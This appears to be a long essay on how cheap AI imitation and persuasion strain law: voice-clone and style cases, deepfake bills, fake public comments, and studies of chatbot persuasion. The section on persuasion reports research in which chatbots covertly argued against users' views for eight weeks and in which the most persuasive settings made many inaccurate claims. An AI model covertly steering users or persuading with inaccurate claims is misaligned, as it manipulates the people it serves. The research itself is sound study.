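Copyright in a sound recording covers the sounds on it. Section 114(b) of the Copyright Act lets anyone make a separate recording of other sounds, even if they "imitate or simulate" the original. The House committee that reported on the 1976 Act understood this to let a performer copy someone else's performance as exactly as possible. The imitator still has to pay the songwriter, who holds a separate copyright, but once a song has been released, the imitator can get a licence to make an audio recording of it without the songwriter's agreement.

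Congress was addressing an existing practice. In the late 1960s and 1970s, British budget labels sold albums on which session musicians, including a young Elton John, copied current hits.

Imitating a star's singing used to require a capable singer, a band and a studio. Few people could pass for any particular star, and each of them could refuse the job. If an imitation cost $2,000 a song, 500 songs would cost $1 million, compared with $500 for a program priced at $1 a song.

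Section 114(b) does not limit how many imitations a person may make, or how they make them. Congress had little reason to consider a limit when each imitation was expensive, so the lack of one does not show that Congress approved of unlimited imitation.

Copyright owners have some leverage over developers who train models on recordings, because training requires copying the files, whereas a singer learns by listening, which makes no copy in the legal sense. Section 114(b) does not excuse the developer's copying. When record companies sued the music generator Suno in 2024, Suno relied on section 114(b) to defend the songs it produced, but had to argue fair use, a broader defence for certain kinds of copying, to defend the training.

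The 2023 song "Heart on My Sleeve", which imitated Drake and The Weeknd, showed how little copyright protects against imitation itself. YouTube said it removed the song because of a sample, a piece of an existing recording. Without the sample, the record company would have had a much weaker copyright complaint.

### Style, skill and shame

Copyright generally does not protect an artist's style, and until recently many artists could accept that. Geddes argues in *The New Art Forgers* that they relied instead on the difficulty of imitation, which she identifies as a latent structural constraint in Surden's sense, and on community norms. French chefs, for example, shame colleagues who use a recipe without credit and stop sharing information with them.

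Imitating a style is lawful, so the deterrence condition has no sanction term and reduces to G > C, meaning imitation is worthwhile whenever the gain exceeds the cost. No sanction therefore offsets the fall in cost. In 2023 the New York artist Tomer Hanuka found 400 images in his style for sale under his name. If each took an illustrator ten hours, making them all would take 4,000 hours, or about two years of full-time work.

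Norms against imitation restrain some imitators better than others. Three days after the Korean illustrator Kim Jung Gi died in 2022, a developer called 5you released a model that imitated his drawings and asked users to credit 5you. Fans were furious, and some sent death threats. That is an ugly way to enforce a norm, and it works only against people who can be identified and who care what others think. An anonymous seller on an online marketplace has much less to fear. Geddes also points out that nobody can shame a machine for plagiarism.

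Style can count in deciding whether one work infringes another. In *Steinberg v. Columbia Pictures* (1987), which concerned a film poster that resembled a *New Yorker* cover, the judge treated style as one ingredient of protected expression. Courts have also found infringement in works that shared another work's "total concept and feel". These cases help an artist when someone reworks a particular drawing of hers, but not when someone uses her style to depict something she never drew.

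Geddes wants Congress to let artists sue when someone sells an imitation under their name, but she would not ban imitation of style, which she values as homage and as a source of new work. The Supreme Court largely ruled out such suits in *Dastar v. Twentieth Century Fox* (2003), when it held that a federal ban on false claims about the origin of goods concerns who produced the physical object, not who created the work it contains. Her proposal would help Hanuka with the 400 images if he could find the seller, but it would not help an illustrator who loses commissions to pictures known to be AI-made.

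### Is free imitation a mistake?

A defender of the present law can reply that it leaves style free deliberately. Painters and jazz musicians learn by copying one another, and new styles grow out of old ones. If those are the reasons for leaving style free, they don't depend on how hard imitation is, and easier imitation may even be a benefit, because it lets people without training take part. The US Copyright Office took a similar view in July 2024, when it recommended a federal law on digital replicas of people but advised against extending it to artistic style.

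Lichtman's theory also supports this reply. A court that protected style would have to decide where one illustrator's style ended and another's began, and which of them had it first. Lichtman thinks copyright should avoid these disputes, and they are even harder to settle when a picture comes from a model trained on millions of works.

The reply is weaker on income. Human imitators were slow, so an artist with a successful style could usually sell a good deal of work before others caught up. In June 2025, two federal judges in California disagreed about how much this mattered. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup compared authors' fears of competition from AI to a complaint about teaching schoolchildren to write well. Two days later, in *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria rejected the comparison because one person with a model can produce countless competing works. He still ruled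 for Meta because the plaintiffs had not offered good evidence of harm from such competition.

Chhabria's point is about whether developers should pay to train on an artist's work. It does not depend on anyone owning a style, and human illustrators remain as free as before to imitate one.

### Singers who sued

Voices are easier to protect than styles because each voice belongs to an identifiable person. American courts have protected voices through the right of publicity, a person's right to control commercial use of their name, likeness or voice.

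*Midler v. Ford* (1988) arose after an advertising agency asked Bette Midler to sing "Do You Want to Dance" in a car commercial and she refused. The agency obtained permission to use the song, hired one of Midler's former backing singers, Ula Hedwig, and told her to sound as much like Midler's record as possible. All of this apparently complied with copyright law.

In Midler's case, the federal appeals court said that a voice cannot be copyrighted because its sounds are not "fixed". That left California free to protect it, as Loren's account of unfixed works would suggest. The court held that advertisers commit a wrong when they deliberately imitate a professional singer's distinctive, widely known voice to sell a product. A jury later awarded Midler $400,000.

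The same court applied the rule in *Waits v. Frito-Lay* (1992), a case over a Doritos commercial. Tom Waits refused on principle to advertise anything, so the ad agency hired Stephen Carter, a Texan musician who had performed Waits's songs for years. The agency worried that Carter sounded too much like Waits and asked him to tone down the imitation, but nobody liked the toned-down version. The jury awarded Waits about $2.5 million, mostly in punitive damages, and the appeals court upheld nearly all of it.

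In both cases, the imitator was a person who could testify about what the agency had asked for. Someone who uses a voice clone does not need to hire an imitator, so there may be no such witness, though the generator's records may show what the user typed.

The *Midler* rule has two limits that matter more now. It covers advertising, so it does not clearly prohibit a new song in a cloned voice. It also protects only famous voices, which made sense when nobody had much reason to pay for an imitation of an unknown speaker.

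*Lehrman v. Lovo* (2025) concerned Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage, two voice actors who were not famous. They recorded scripts for anonymous clients on the freelance site Fiverr, for $1,200 and $400 respectively. According to their complaint, the clients worked for the speech company Lovo and said the recordings were for research or testing. Lovo then sold clones of both voices under invented names. Its customers would have paid far more to hire the actors for each new script.

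In July 2025 Judge Paul Oetken of the federal court in New York ruled that Lovo's clones did not infringe copyright in the actors' recordings, because section 114(b) permits imitation. He also dismissed their federal trademark claims, but let them pursue claims for breach of contract and under a New York statute that forbids using a person's voice for advertising or trade without written consent. Sage could also pursue a copyright claim over Lovo's use of her actual recordings.

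The judge decided only which claims could go forward, so the actors had not yet proved anything. The decision still shows how far section 114(b) reaches, because the judge applied a permission written for human performers to a program that had copied the actors' own voices. Their best claims rested on a contract and a state statute, and many people whose voices are cloned from a podcast will have no such contract.

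### New rights in a voice or face

Tennessee acted first with the ELVIS Act, which Governor Bill Lee signed in March 2024. It protects everyone's voice and defines "voice" to include a simulation. It also applies to anyone who supplies software whose main purpose is to produce a person's voice or likeness without permission. Makers of general-purpose audio tools will argue that their products have many lawful uses. Record companies can sue on behalf of artists who are under exclusive contract.

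Because a human impressionist can also simulate a voice, the Tennessee statute comes close to forbidding what section 114(b) allows. Federal copyright law overrides conflicting state law, so a defendant who made an ordinary soundalike record could reasonably argue that Tennessee cannot punish it. *Midler* mostly avoided this problem because it dealt only with advertising.

A federal statute would settle the conflict, and the Copyright Office recommended one in its July 2024 report. The recommended law would protect everyone, not just celebrities, from people who knowingly distribute realistic digital replicas of them without consent. People could license the right to their replicas but not sell it outright. That limit would matter to a young singer whose first record company asks for rights to her voice as well as her songs.

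The NO FAKES Act is the bill that has come closest to passing. *Senate Judiciary Moves NO FAKES Act One Step Closer to Passage* (McDermott, 2026) reports that the Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously on 18 June 2026 and that it would create a federal intellectual property right in a person's voice and likeness. The bill would cover all Americans (Ripon Advance, *Senate Judiciary Committee passes Blackburn’s bipartisan NO FAKES Act*, 2026) and require online platforms to remove deepfakes that the person shown had not licensed (Roll Call, *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee*, 2026). In July it was on its way to the full Senate (Siler, *Senate Judiciary Committee Unanimously Advances NO FAKES Act*, 2026).

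Denmark plans to put a similar right in its copyright act. Political parties agreed on this in June 2025, and the European Commission commented on the government's draft in February 2026, according to IP Helpdesk's *Denmark's proposed copyright rules on deepfakes* (2026). The draft was to take effect on 1 July 2026, but the culture minister, Zenia Stampe, did not introduce the bill until 8 October. She hopes it will come into force at the new year, according to B.T.'s *Kulturminister vil forbyde at dele AI-kopier af personer* (2026). The bill would forbid sharing realistic digital imitations of anyone's appearance or voice without consent, and would also protect artists against imitations of their performances.

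| Rule | What it protects | Who can use it | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Midler* and *Waits*, California | A distinctive, widely known voice, against deliberate imitation in advertising | Famous singers | In force |
| New York Civil Rights Law | Name, likeness and voice, against use in advertising or trade | Any living person | In force |
| ELVIS Act, Tennessee | Name, likeness and voice, including a simulated voice | Everyone, and some record companies for their artists | In force since July 2024 |
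| NO FAKES Act, federal | Voice and visual likeness, against unlicensed AI replicas | Everyone | Bill, approved in committee |
| Danish copyright bill | Appearance, voice and artists' performances, against realistic digital imitation | Everyone | Bill, introduced in October 2026 |

Some people disagree with Denmark's choice to regulate deepfakes through copyright law. *The Danish approach to copyright and deepfakes* (Karttunen, 2026), a research note for the European Parliament, describes a debate over which legal framework is best and whether Europe needs new rights at all. The Dutch copyright scholar Bernt Hugenholtz called the plan the right idea in the wrong legal framework. The Danish parliament's culture committee raised his criticism in a written question to the minister (Kulturudvalget, 2025), noting that copyright exists to help people share and sell creative work through licences,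 whereas this bill aims to stop sharing.

Copyright law is attractive in practice because platforms already have systems for removing infringing material. Ordinary people will need those systems because, as Lindahl's *Denmark takes a stand against deepfakes* explains, the Danish proposal carries no criminal penalties and victims must bring their own civil claims. Few people will sue a stranger over one humiliating clip, but many would fill in a removal form. The fraud and robocall rules that apply to faked calls do not help them, because such a clip involves no phone call or attempt to take money.

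### Who decides what counts as satire?

Laws that make it easy to remove fakes do the same for jokes. In *Tell Congress*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, Trendacosta (2026) argues that the NO FAKES Act would add a layer of internet censorship instead of addressing the privacy harms that replicas cause.

The bill's penalties give that objection some force. Platforms could owe up to $750,000 per work and would have to monitor for replicas, according to Tech Times' *NO FAKES Act Heads to Senate Vote June 18* (2026). If a platform sees a one in 1,000 chance that keeping a disputed parody online would cost it the full amount, its expected loss is $750, more than most single clips earn. The platform would do better to delete the clip, even though it is almost certainly lawful. The parodist, like the victim of a deepfake, is unlikely to sue.

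Courts have stretched the right of publicity before. In *White v. Samsung* (1992), the court that had decided *Midler* let the game show presenter Vanna White sue over an advertisement that showed a robot in a blonde wig beside a game board. Nobody could have mistaken the robot for her. Judge Alex Kozinski, who wanted the court to rehear the case, warned that protecting celebrities too strongly would stifle the creativity of those who came after them. A rule limited to realistic replicas avoids that excess because it would not cover the robot.

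Exceptions for satire help, but they are hard to word clearly. The ELVIS Act excuses comment, satire and parody as far as the First Amendment protects them, which gives a platform very little guidance on any particular clip. The Danish bill allows satire, parody and political criticism unless they amount to misinformation that seriously endangers others, according to Euronews' *Denmark introduces bill to protect people’s faces and voices from deepfakes* (2026). The Danish think tank Justitia objected to a similar clause in an earlier draft because Danish law does not clearly define "misinformation", and the Danish parliament's culture committee (Kulturudvalget) raised the same concern with the minister.

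A requirement to label replicas would burden speech less than a ban. A clear label would prevent most deception, so labeling would suit a political sketch. It would not help Lehrman and Sage, because their clones were marketed as synthetic voices and could replace them anyway. A strict consent rule, as in the New York statute, therefore seems better suited to commercial use, with a narrower rule for other clips that people could mistake for real.

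Somebody turned a photograph from Stampe's profile into a video in which she seemed to speak. She found it invasive, even though such clips may carry a satire label. She told B.T. that the courts will have to decide when satire is only an excuse, and that this will be difficult.

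## Which rules count on persuasion and participation taking effort?

A letter to a council or regulator shows that somebody cared enough to write it. Economists call such an act a costly signal, meaning one that is informative because an insincere person would not make the effort. Michael Spence developed the idea in 1973 to explain why employers might value a degree even if the course taught nothing useful for the job.

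Suppose a town council plans to cut a bus route, and writing a letter takes an hour that most residents value at £15. A nurse who takes the bus to her night shifts would pay up to £40 to be heard, while a neighbour who vaguely likes buses would pay up to £2. Only the nurse writes, so the council can infer that its letters come from people with a good deal at stake. The inference holds as long as writing costs more than £2 and less than £40. Once a chatbot cuts the cost to 10p, both write, and the council can no longer tell from a letter how much is at stake for its sender.

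Effort was never a fair test of how much someone cares. A nurse who works two jobs or struggles to write in English might care a great deal and still not write a letter, and a chatbot lets her be heard. A letter sent in the name of someone who never sent one is a more serious problem. Checking identities would catch that letter, but it would not show how much a real sender cares.

Officials have long tried to take into account how little effort some letters require. In surveys, US congressional staff say that a personal message influences an undecided member more than a form email. That distinction is now hard to draw. In 2020 Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner of Cornell University sent about 32,000 emails to American state legislators, some written by students and others by the language model GPT-3. The response rate for the GPT-3 emails was lower by less than two percentage points.

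Petition rules are also based on the assumption that gathering support takes effort. Colorado once banned paying people to collect signatures for a ballot proposal, partly on the theory that a proposal with real support would attract volunteers. The Supreme Court struck down the ban in *Meyer v. Grant* (1988) because it restricted political speech. The Court thought the required number of signatures was enough to ensure that a proposal had public support.

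### Comments in other people's names

Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, an American federal agency that plans a new rule must usually publish the proposal, accept written comments from anyone, and consider them. Courts also expect the agency to answer significant comments. The agency does not have to count comments or follow the majority. One reply may be enough for a million identical emails, but a court can strike down a rule if the agency ignored a single engineer's letter about a faulty calculation.

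A flood of fake comments can matter in practice, though in principle it should change little. Somebody has to read them to find a useful one, such as an engineer's letter, and politicians treat the number of comments as evidence of public feeling.

In 2017 the FCC proposed to repeal its net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from favouring some traffic over the rest. The agency received more than 22 million comments, and New York's attorney general reported in 2021 that nearly 18 million were fake. Broadband companies had paid for a $4.2 million campaign for repeal that submitted more than 8.5 million comments, most of them in the names of real people without their consent. A 19-year-old student who opposed the repeal submitted 7.7 million under invented names.

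The industry's comments cost about 49 cents each, so forging support was cheap well before chatbots. But some of the forgeries could be detected from their wording. The data scientist Jeff Kao found about 1.3 million comments that software had assembled from the same sentence by swapping in synonyms. A language model can write each comment afresh, which makes that kind of search ineffective.

In June 2025 the air quality regulator for Los Angeles and the surrounding counties voted 7–5 against rules to phase out gas-powered appliances, after receiving more than 20,000 comments opposing them. Its spokesperson called the number unusually high, according to Canary Media's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules*. The comments came from CiviClick, which sells an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform", and a public affairs consultant has taken credit for the campaign, according to a Los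 Angeles Times report reprinted by GovTech. CleanTechnica's *Advocates call on California attorney general* (2026) reports that when the regulator's staff contacted a sample of the supposed senders, at least three said they had not written to the agency or did not know of the message.

Three denials don't establish how many of the 20,000 emails were sent without consent, and a resident who knowingly used the platform did nothing wrong. The close vote also doesn't prove that the emails decided the outcome. Lawmakers have asked the state's attorney general to investigate. CleanTechnica's *California lawmakers urge attorney general to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026) reports that a coalition organised by a business group used a similar platform, Speak4, to email board members of the San Francisco Bay Area's air regulator.

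A similar problem arose in New Mexico over an air quality permit for Project Jupiter, a planned data centre. An Albuquerque resident told officials that someone had submitted comments supporting it under her name without her knowledge. Bowling's *New Mexico AG finds 'substantial share' of Project Jupiter public comments* (2026) reports that the attorney general wrote in October 2026 that a "substantial share" of the comments raised concerns. SEJ's *Ohio Grapples With Fake Comments On Clean Energy* (2026) describes seemingly fake feedback against renewable energy. It is unclear whether AI played any part in either state, since people can submit comments under someone else's name without it.

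### What employers lost

The best evidence on what happens when writing stops being a signal comes from hiring. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) is an observational study of Freelancer.com, where employers post small jobs and freelancers apply with a price and a short written proposal. It uses the site's records of about 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications between January 2021 and July 2024. The records include when each worker opened a job and when they applied.

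They had a language model grade how closely each proposal was tailored to the job, using nine criteria, such as whether the writer had understood the task. Criteria specific to the job counted double, and a proposal that nearly copied another by the same worker scored zero on them. Total scores could range from 0 to 18.

| | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Average score of a proposal | 5.2 | 7.5, or 11.9 if written with the site's AI tool |
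| Price cut that would help a worker as much as a one-step better proposal | $26 | $15 |
| Workers who spent longer on a proposal | Scored higher | Scored lower, if they used the AI tool |
| Did a better proposal predict a five-star job? | Yes | No |
| Average applications per job | 29 | 63 |

A "step" in the table is one standard deviation, a usual measure of how much proposals vary. Most of the later scores date from after March 2024. Bids averaged a little under $150, so a good proposal used to be worth a substantial discount. Proposals took very little work, since the average worker before ChatGPT applied about a minute and a half after opening a job. Employers could still learn something from that small effort, because careless workers did not make it.

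Galdin and Silbert then built a model of the market before ChatGPT and simulated what would happen if employers could learn nothing from written proposals. Employers hired workers in the top fifth by ability 19 per cent less often and those in the bottom fifth 14 per cent more often, and wages fell by 5 per cent. The actual change may be smaller, because real employers still gave some weight to a good proposal. Employers in the simulation gained slightly, because lower wages more than made up for weaker workers. Able workers lost because they could no longer show that they were worth more.

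A regulator that stops trusting letters from the public may still be able to do its job, but people who really did spend an evening explaining what a rule would do to them would lose out.

### Putting a price back

When technology removes a useful inconvenience, officials can deliberately add another. In his blog essay *Levels of Friction*, Zvi Mowshowitz argues that some inconveniences are "load bearing" and that a replacement should be a payment if possible, because somebody receives the money, while wasted time benefits nobody.

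Ireland's Commissioner for Environmental Information hears appeals when public bodies refuse requests for environmental information, and already charges €50 per appeal. In April 2026 the office also stopped accepting appeals by email because staff were struggling with long AI-written submissions, some of them inaccurate or irrelevant. Staff hoped that a web form with a word limit would help, and the office still accepts appeals by post. TheStory.ie's *Commissioner for Environmental Information stops accepting appeals through email* (2026) quotes internal messages in which one official pointed out that people could paste AI text into the form, and another worried about accessibility.

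The word limit partly offsets the advantage that chatbots give writers, since a chatbot can produce ten pages faster than an official can read one. The fee does more to prevent floods of comments, because at €50 each, 20,000 comments would cost €1 million. But a fee would be a bad way to run a public consultation, because it could deter a pensioner who can spare an hour more easily than €50, while having little effect on a trade association that can spare both.

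Confirming that a real person sent the comment is easier. New Mexico's environment department changed its comment portal in August 2026 after reports of fraudulent submissions, according to KSFR's *New Mexico environment department updates public comment portal following fraud reports* (2026). Even a confirmation email would have alerted the Albuquerque resident if the forger had used her real address. An agency that wants to know how many people support a rule would do better to survey a random sample, since the people who write in were never typical. It could then read the comments for facts it had missed. Once somebody has checked those facts, they are just as useful if the commenter used a chatbot.

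### Why a lawyer may write but not visit

A chatbot can also argue with the people it reaches, and several legal rules are based on the assumption that one-to-one persuasion takes a skilled person's time. American lawyers may advertise, but strict rules limit how they can approach possible clients directly. In *Ohralik v. Ohio State Bar Association* (1978), a lawyer visited an 18-year-old car crash victim in hospital, where she lay in traction, and signed her up as a client. The Supreme Court upheld his punishment. It reasoned that a trained advocate can press for an immediate answer, leaving no time to compare or reflect, and that nobody else hears what he says.

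Ten years later, in *Shapero v. Kentucky Bar Association*, the Court held that a state could not forbid lawyers from sending truthful letters to people they knew were facing foreclosure. A letter puts far less pressure on its reader than a lawyer does in person, because the reader can set it aside.

When the Court drew this line between in-person solicitation and letters, the most forceful kind of persuasion was also the hardest for a firm to do in bulk. A lawyer could post 10,000 letters but not make 10,000 hospital visits. A chatbot can write to every accident victim in a state and answer each one's doubts within a second. The American Bar Association's model rule on solicitation, revised in 2018, forbids "live person-to-person contact" for profit with most strangers, but its official comment excludes text messages and other writing that people can easily disregard. The rule would therefore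 probably permit a firm's text chatbot. A voice chatbot is harder to classify, because it puts the victim under the pressure of a conversation but is not a person. Either way, it would have to comply with the robocall rules.

One of the Court's reasons, that in-person solicitation is hard to review afterward, carries less weight against a chatbot. Its conversation with the woman in traction would leave a transcript, so a bar association could read exactly what it had said.

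The doctrine of undue influence lets a person escape a contract that someone obtained by overbearing persuasion. In *Odorizzi v. Bloomfield School District* (1966), a teacher had resigned after two school officials came to his home when he had gone about 40 hours without sleep. A California appeal court listed the usual signs of excessive pressure, including an unusual time or place, a demand to finish at once, several persuaders against one person, and the absence of independent advisers. Each of these once took some effort to arrange. A sales chatbot routinely talks to people who are alone at two in the morning, so judges applying the list may have to ask whether the seller exploited the situation or merely answered a customer who couldn't sleep.

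English courts, and many American ones, can also presume undue influence when someone who trusts an adviser agrees to a deal that is hard to explain any other way. That kind of trust used to require a long acquaintance or a profession such as medicine. A company may also gain it through a chatbot that talks to a lonely customer every evening for a year, but courts developed the presumption for human advisers.

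Cooling-off rights are simpler because the customer does not have to prove pressure. An FTC rule from the 1970s, written in response to persuasion in the home, gives Americans three business days to cancel many purchases from door-to-door sellers. It does not cover sales made entirely online or by phone. The EU gives consumers 14 days to cancel most contracts made at a distance or on the doorstep, so its rule already applies to sales by chatbot. Americans have no general federal right to cancel such a sale.

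### How well the machines argue

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), later published in *Science*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues measured how well chatbots persuade people. They collected about 77,000 responses from British adults on 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement, talked with one of 19 AI models for nine minutes on average, and rated it again. The comparison group had no persuasive conversation.

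A typical persuasive conversation with an AI model moved opinion by about 9 points on a 100-point scale. Conversation was 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model. For one model, between 36 and 42 per cent of the effect remained a month later.

The models persuaded people mainly with facts, or things that sounded like facts. Telling a model to use evidence made it 27 per cent more persuasive than just telling it to be persuasive, while giving it personal information about the listener added less than one point. Training and instructions mattered more than the size of the model. The most persuasive settings were also less accurate. Combining them gave an estimated effect of 15.9 points, with nearly 30 per cent of the claims inaccurate. Lying did not seem to help, since a model told to invent its evidence was no more persuasive.

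A study of real elections, published in *Nature* in the same week, found smaller effects in the United States. Researchers recruited 2,306 Americans before the 2024 presidential election and matched each with a chatbot that argued for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris (Nature Asia, *Artificial intelligence*, 2025). The participants knew the chatbot would try to persuade them. The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her, roughly four times the effect of traditional advertising in earlier elections (Science in Poland, *AI chatbots can sway voters*). The shifts in Canada and Poland averaged about ten points, perhaps because opinions of Trump and Harris were already more settled (Smithsonian Magazine, *Can chatting with an AI bot shift our political beliefs*). About a third of the effect remained weeks later (Petrova, *AI can change political opinions*, 2025).

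Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested the assumption behind the solicitation rules more directly by comparing AI with expert persuaders. In text conversations with strangers, AI moved opinion 4.6 points more than elite competitive debaters, who had chosen the topics and prepared for hours, and 5.9 points more than professional canvassers. In a separate test, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased donations by 6.6p per person, and AI increased them by 21.3p.

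AI's advantage came from speed. It wrote about 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in a minute and a half. When limited to the debaters' pace and length, AI did no better than they did. Listeners' sense that a partner had made things up bore almost no relation to how many of its claims were wrong.

The canvassers earned £140 an hour, so a ten-minute conversation cost about £23 in pay. Five to ten months later, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Neither the canvassers nor AI had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate about four and a half months after the conversation.

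AI can also persuade people to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. A conversation with AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in the other. Most of the extra signatures came from people who already sympathised. These are real supporters' signatures, so no identity check would remove them, but they make a petition's total a weaker measure of how many people cared enough to sign unprompted.

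### Who will sit through the conversation?

All of these studies paid people to take part. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025), co-written by Yale political scientist Joshua Kalla, examines what a campaign would have to spend. Running a conversation cost about five cents, but recruiting a voter through a paid survey site brought the total to about $2.39. The researchers estimated that AI would cost $48 to $74 per persuaded voter. By comparison, if ordinary advertising costs $50 per thousand views and one view in 2,000 persuades someone, each persuaded voter costs $100. AI is cheaper on these figures, but not drastically so.

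Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested AI persuasion without a captive audience. They built a general-purpose chatbot and randomly assigned 3,160 American voters who already used it for everyday tasks to different versions for eight weeks. One version quietly argued against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. Some users of the ordinary version had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

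Eight weeks of quiet argument shifted opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the one open conversation. On a yes-or-no question about a $1,500 monthly payment, the shifts were about 1 point and 21 points, respectively. Four in ten users of the quiet version never encountered the argument, even after the researchers added news stories and prompts to encourage talk about the economy. Those who did changed their opinions only a little. Users also rated the quiet version as more biased and were less willing to recommend it.

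This is good evidence that an AI company could not secretly swing an election with one hidden instruction. It is weaker evidence about a determined company, because the researchers told the chatbot to be restrained and did not train it to persuade. It also provides little evidence about persuaders who start the conversation. Campaigns already send billions of texts in each American election cycle, and some reportedly use AI to hold two-way conversations with voters.

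For the solicitation rules, both sets of results are consistent with *Shapero* in that most people ignore a message. But the few who reply to a law firm's chatbot then deal with a system that can argue more persuasively than a professional, so they need protection after the conversation has begun. A right to cancel would help them even if no one could prove pressure. Three days may be too short, however, because in a side experiment by Velez and colleagues, about 60 per cent of a chatbot's effect on views of social media remained after three weeks. The EU's 14 days would also end while much of such an effect lasted, although either period gives a customer time to ask a friend.

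### Answering speech with speech

American free speech law generally leaves it to opponents to answer political persuasion. Justice Louis Brandeis wrote in *Whitney v. California* (1927) that, if there is time to expose falsehoods through discussion, "the remedy to be applied is more speech, not enforced silence". The condition about time matters because checking a claim takes far longer than making one, and AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation in the contest with debaters.

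Opponents also have to know what a campaign is saying before they can answer it. Rivals can see a leaflet or a television advertisement, and journalists can check it, but neither can see what a campaign's chatbot says in a million private chats. Requiring campaigns to publish the instructions they give their chatbots, with a sample of conversations, would make some of this visible without forbidding anyone to speak.

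AI also makes counterspeech easier. Velez and colleagues cite a review of nine trials in which conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 0.45 standard deviations on average, and a small charity that could never hire canvassers can now afford a chatbot. Brandeis's remedy of more speech may still work where both sides reach the same listeners, but it works badly for a person who talks to only one side.

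Advertisements remain visible, but viewers may not know how a campaign made them. Campaigns and their allies spent $187 million promoting AI-generated advertisements in the November 2026 midterm elections, more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure, according to a Poynter count reported by Nieman Lab. Republican-affiliated groups placed about 90 per cent of these advertisements. Many uses of AI were mundane, such as replacing stock footage, but Fortune reported in October that one advertisement made a Texas Senate candidate appear to deliver an invented monologue.

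By 11 October, the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had found 220 videos made at least partly with AI, and more than 70 per cent of them did not disclose it. The true share is probably higher, since unlabelled AI videos are harder to identify.

No general federal rule requires a label. The Federal Election Commission declined to write one in 2024 and said the existing ban on fraudulently impersonating a candidate applies whatever technology the impostor uses. More than half of the states have passed laws on election deepfakes, some of which require disclosure, but in August 2025 a federal judge struck down a California ban on free speech grounds. A label is easier to defend in court than a ban, and it would tell Texans that the candidate never gave the speech. It would do less to reduce persuasion because, as Hackenburg and colleagues note, labelling a message as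 AI-generated has not been found to make it less persuasive.

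## How did the law cope when copying became cheaper before?

People circulated pictures of things that never happened before political campaigns did. In 1869 New York prosecutors charged William Mumler with fraud for selling portraits in which a faint figure, supposedly a dead relative, appeared beside the sitter. Photography had made it cheap to produce what looked like a record of a real scene, even a fake one made with darkroom tricks.

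### Photographs

Mumler's preliminary hearing took seven days, according to the American Museum of Photography's *William Mumler*. Kate Scott writes on Oxford University Press's blog that photographers described nine ways to imitate a spirit. One photographer, Abraham Bogardus, brought a picture he had made of the showman P.T. Barnum with Abraham Lincoln's ghost.

According to Connecticut College, Mumler went free because the prosecution could not show which trick had produced the pictures, although the judge found them highly suspicious. That was a demanding requirement, since a picture can be an obvious fake even if nobody knows which of nine methods the photographer used. Draft Rule 901(c) raises a milder version of the same problem because it covers only generative AI.

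Courts went on using ordinary photographs. In *Luco v. United States* (1859), the Supreme Court had already compared photographs of signatures to conclude that a Californian land grant was forged. In 1882 Georgia's chief justice, James Jackson, approved the use of a photograph of a murder victim's slashed throat. He thought the picture would be more accurate than witnesses' memories, according to the magazine Cabinet. *Photographs furnish evidence*, by the legal scholar Jennifer Mnookin, quotes his remark that he could not imagine a more "impartial and truthful witness than the sun".

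Other judges were more cautious. Before photography, jurors had learned about a wound or a building from a witness, sometimes with the help of a map or sketch. A misleading sketch did little harm as long as everyone knew that a person had drawn it. Mnookin's longer history of photographic evidence, published in 1998, describes how judges treated photographs like maps and diagrams, as illustrations of a witness's testimony. Someone who knew the scene had to testify that the picture was accurate. Mnookin's *Photographic Evidence* explains that this person did not have to be the photographer, and notes that American trials have used photographs frequently since the 1880s.

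The requirement works well when the witness remembers the scene independently of the picture, but badly when the witness wants to believe the picture. Mumler's supporters at the hearing included a prominent former judge who was a spiritualist, and grieving customers recognised their relatives in blurred faces.

Judges relaxed the requirement that an eyewitness confirm what a photograph showed once cameras began recording events that nobody had watched. In *People v. Bowley* (1963), the California Supreme Court accepted that a photograph could be evidence in its own right. In *United States v. Taylor* (1976), robbers had locked the bank's staff in the vault before the camera started, so no employee could confirm what the film showed. A federal appeals court accepted the film based on testimony about how the camera worked and who had handled the film. Photography was about 40 years old when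 it became routine in American trials, and courts took roughly another 80 years to stop requiring an eyewitness.

### Handwriting

Gross (2001) observes in *Detection of Deception* that the basic method of identifying handwriting has not changed since Shakespeare's *Twelfth Night*. Someone compares the disputed writing with other samples, either side by side or from memory. In the play, the steward Malvolio relies on memory when he mistakes a love letter forged by his employer's maid for one in his employer's hand.

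English and American courts long relied on witnesses who knew a person's handwriting to identify it. Judges generally did not allow a side-by-side comparison with samples produced for the trial. This was workable when people mostly dealt with neighbours. Cheap paper, schooling and the post then made it ordinary to write to strangers, so a court might find nobody who knew the writer's hand. Writing had become cheaper and easier, but forging a particular person's hand still took practice.

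England allowed handwriting comparisons in civil cases in 1854, and Congress did so for the federal courts in 1913. Both changes created more work for professional examiners, who could compare the handwriting of people they had never met. Mnookin's 2001 history of handwriting evidence describes how courts came to treat these examiners as reliable.

Handwriting examiners had their greatest public success at the 1935 trial of Bruno Hauptmann for kidnapping and murdering the aviator Charles Lindbergh's baby son, where they testified that Hauptmann had written the ransom notes. In *Goodbye to All That, or a Fool's Errand* (2007), the law professor Michael Risinger recalls a magazine article that cast doubt on that testimony. In 1989 he and two colleagues published an attack on the whole field, accusing examiners of resisting independent tests.

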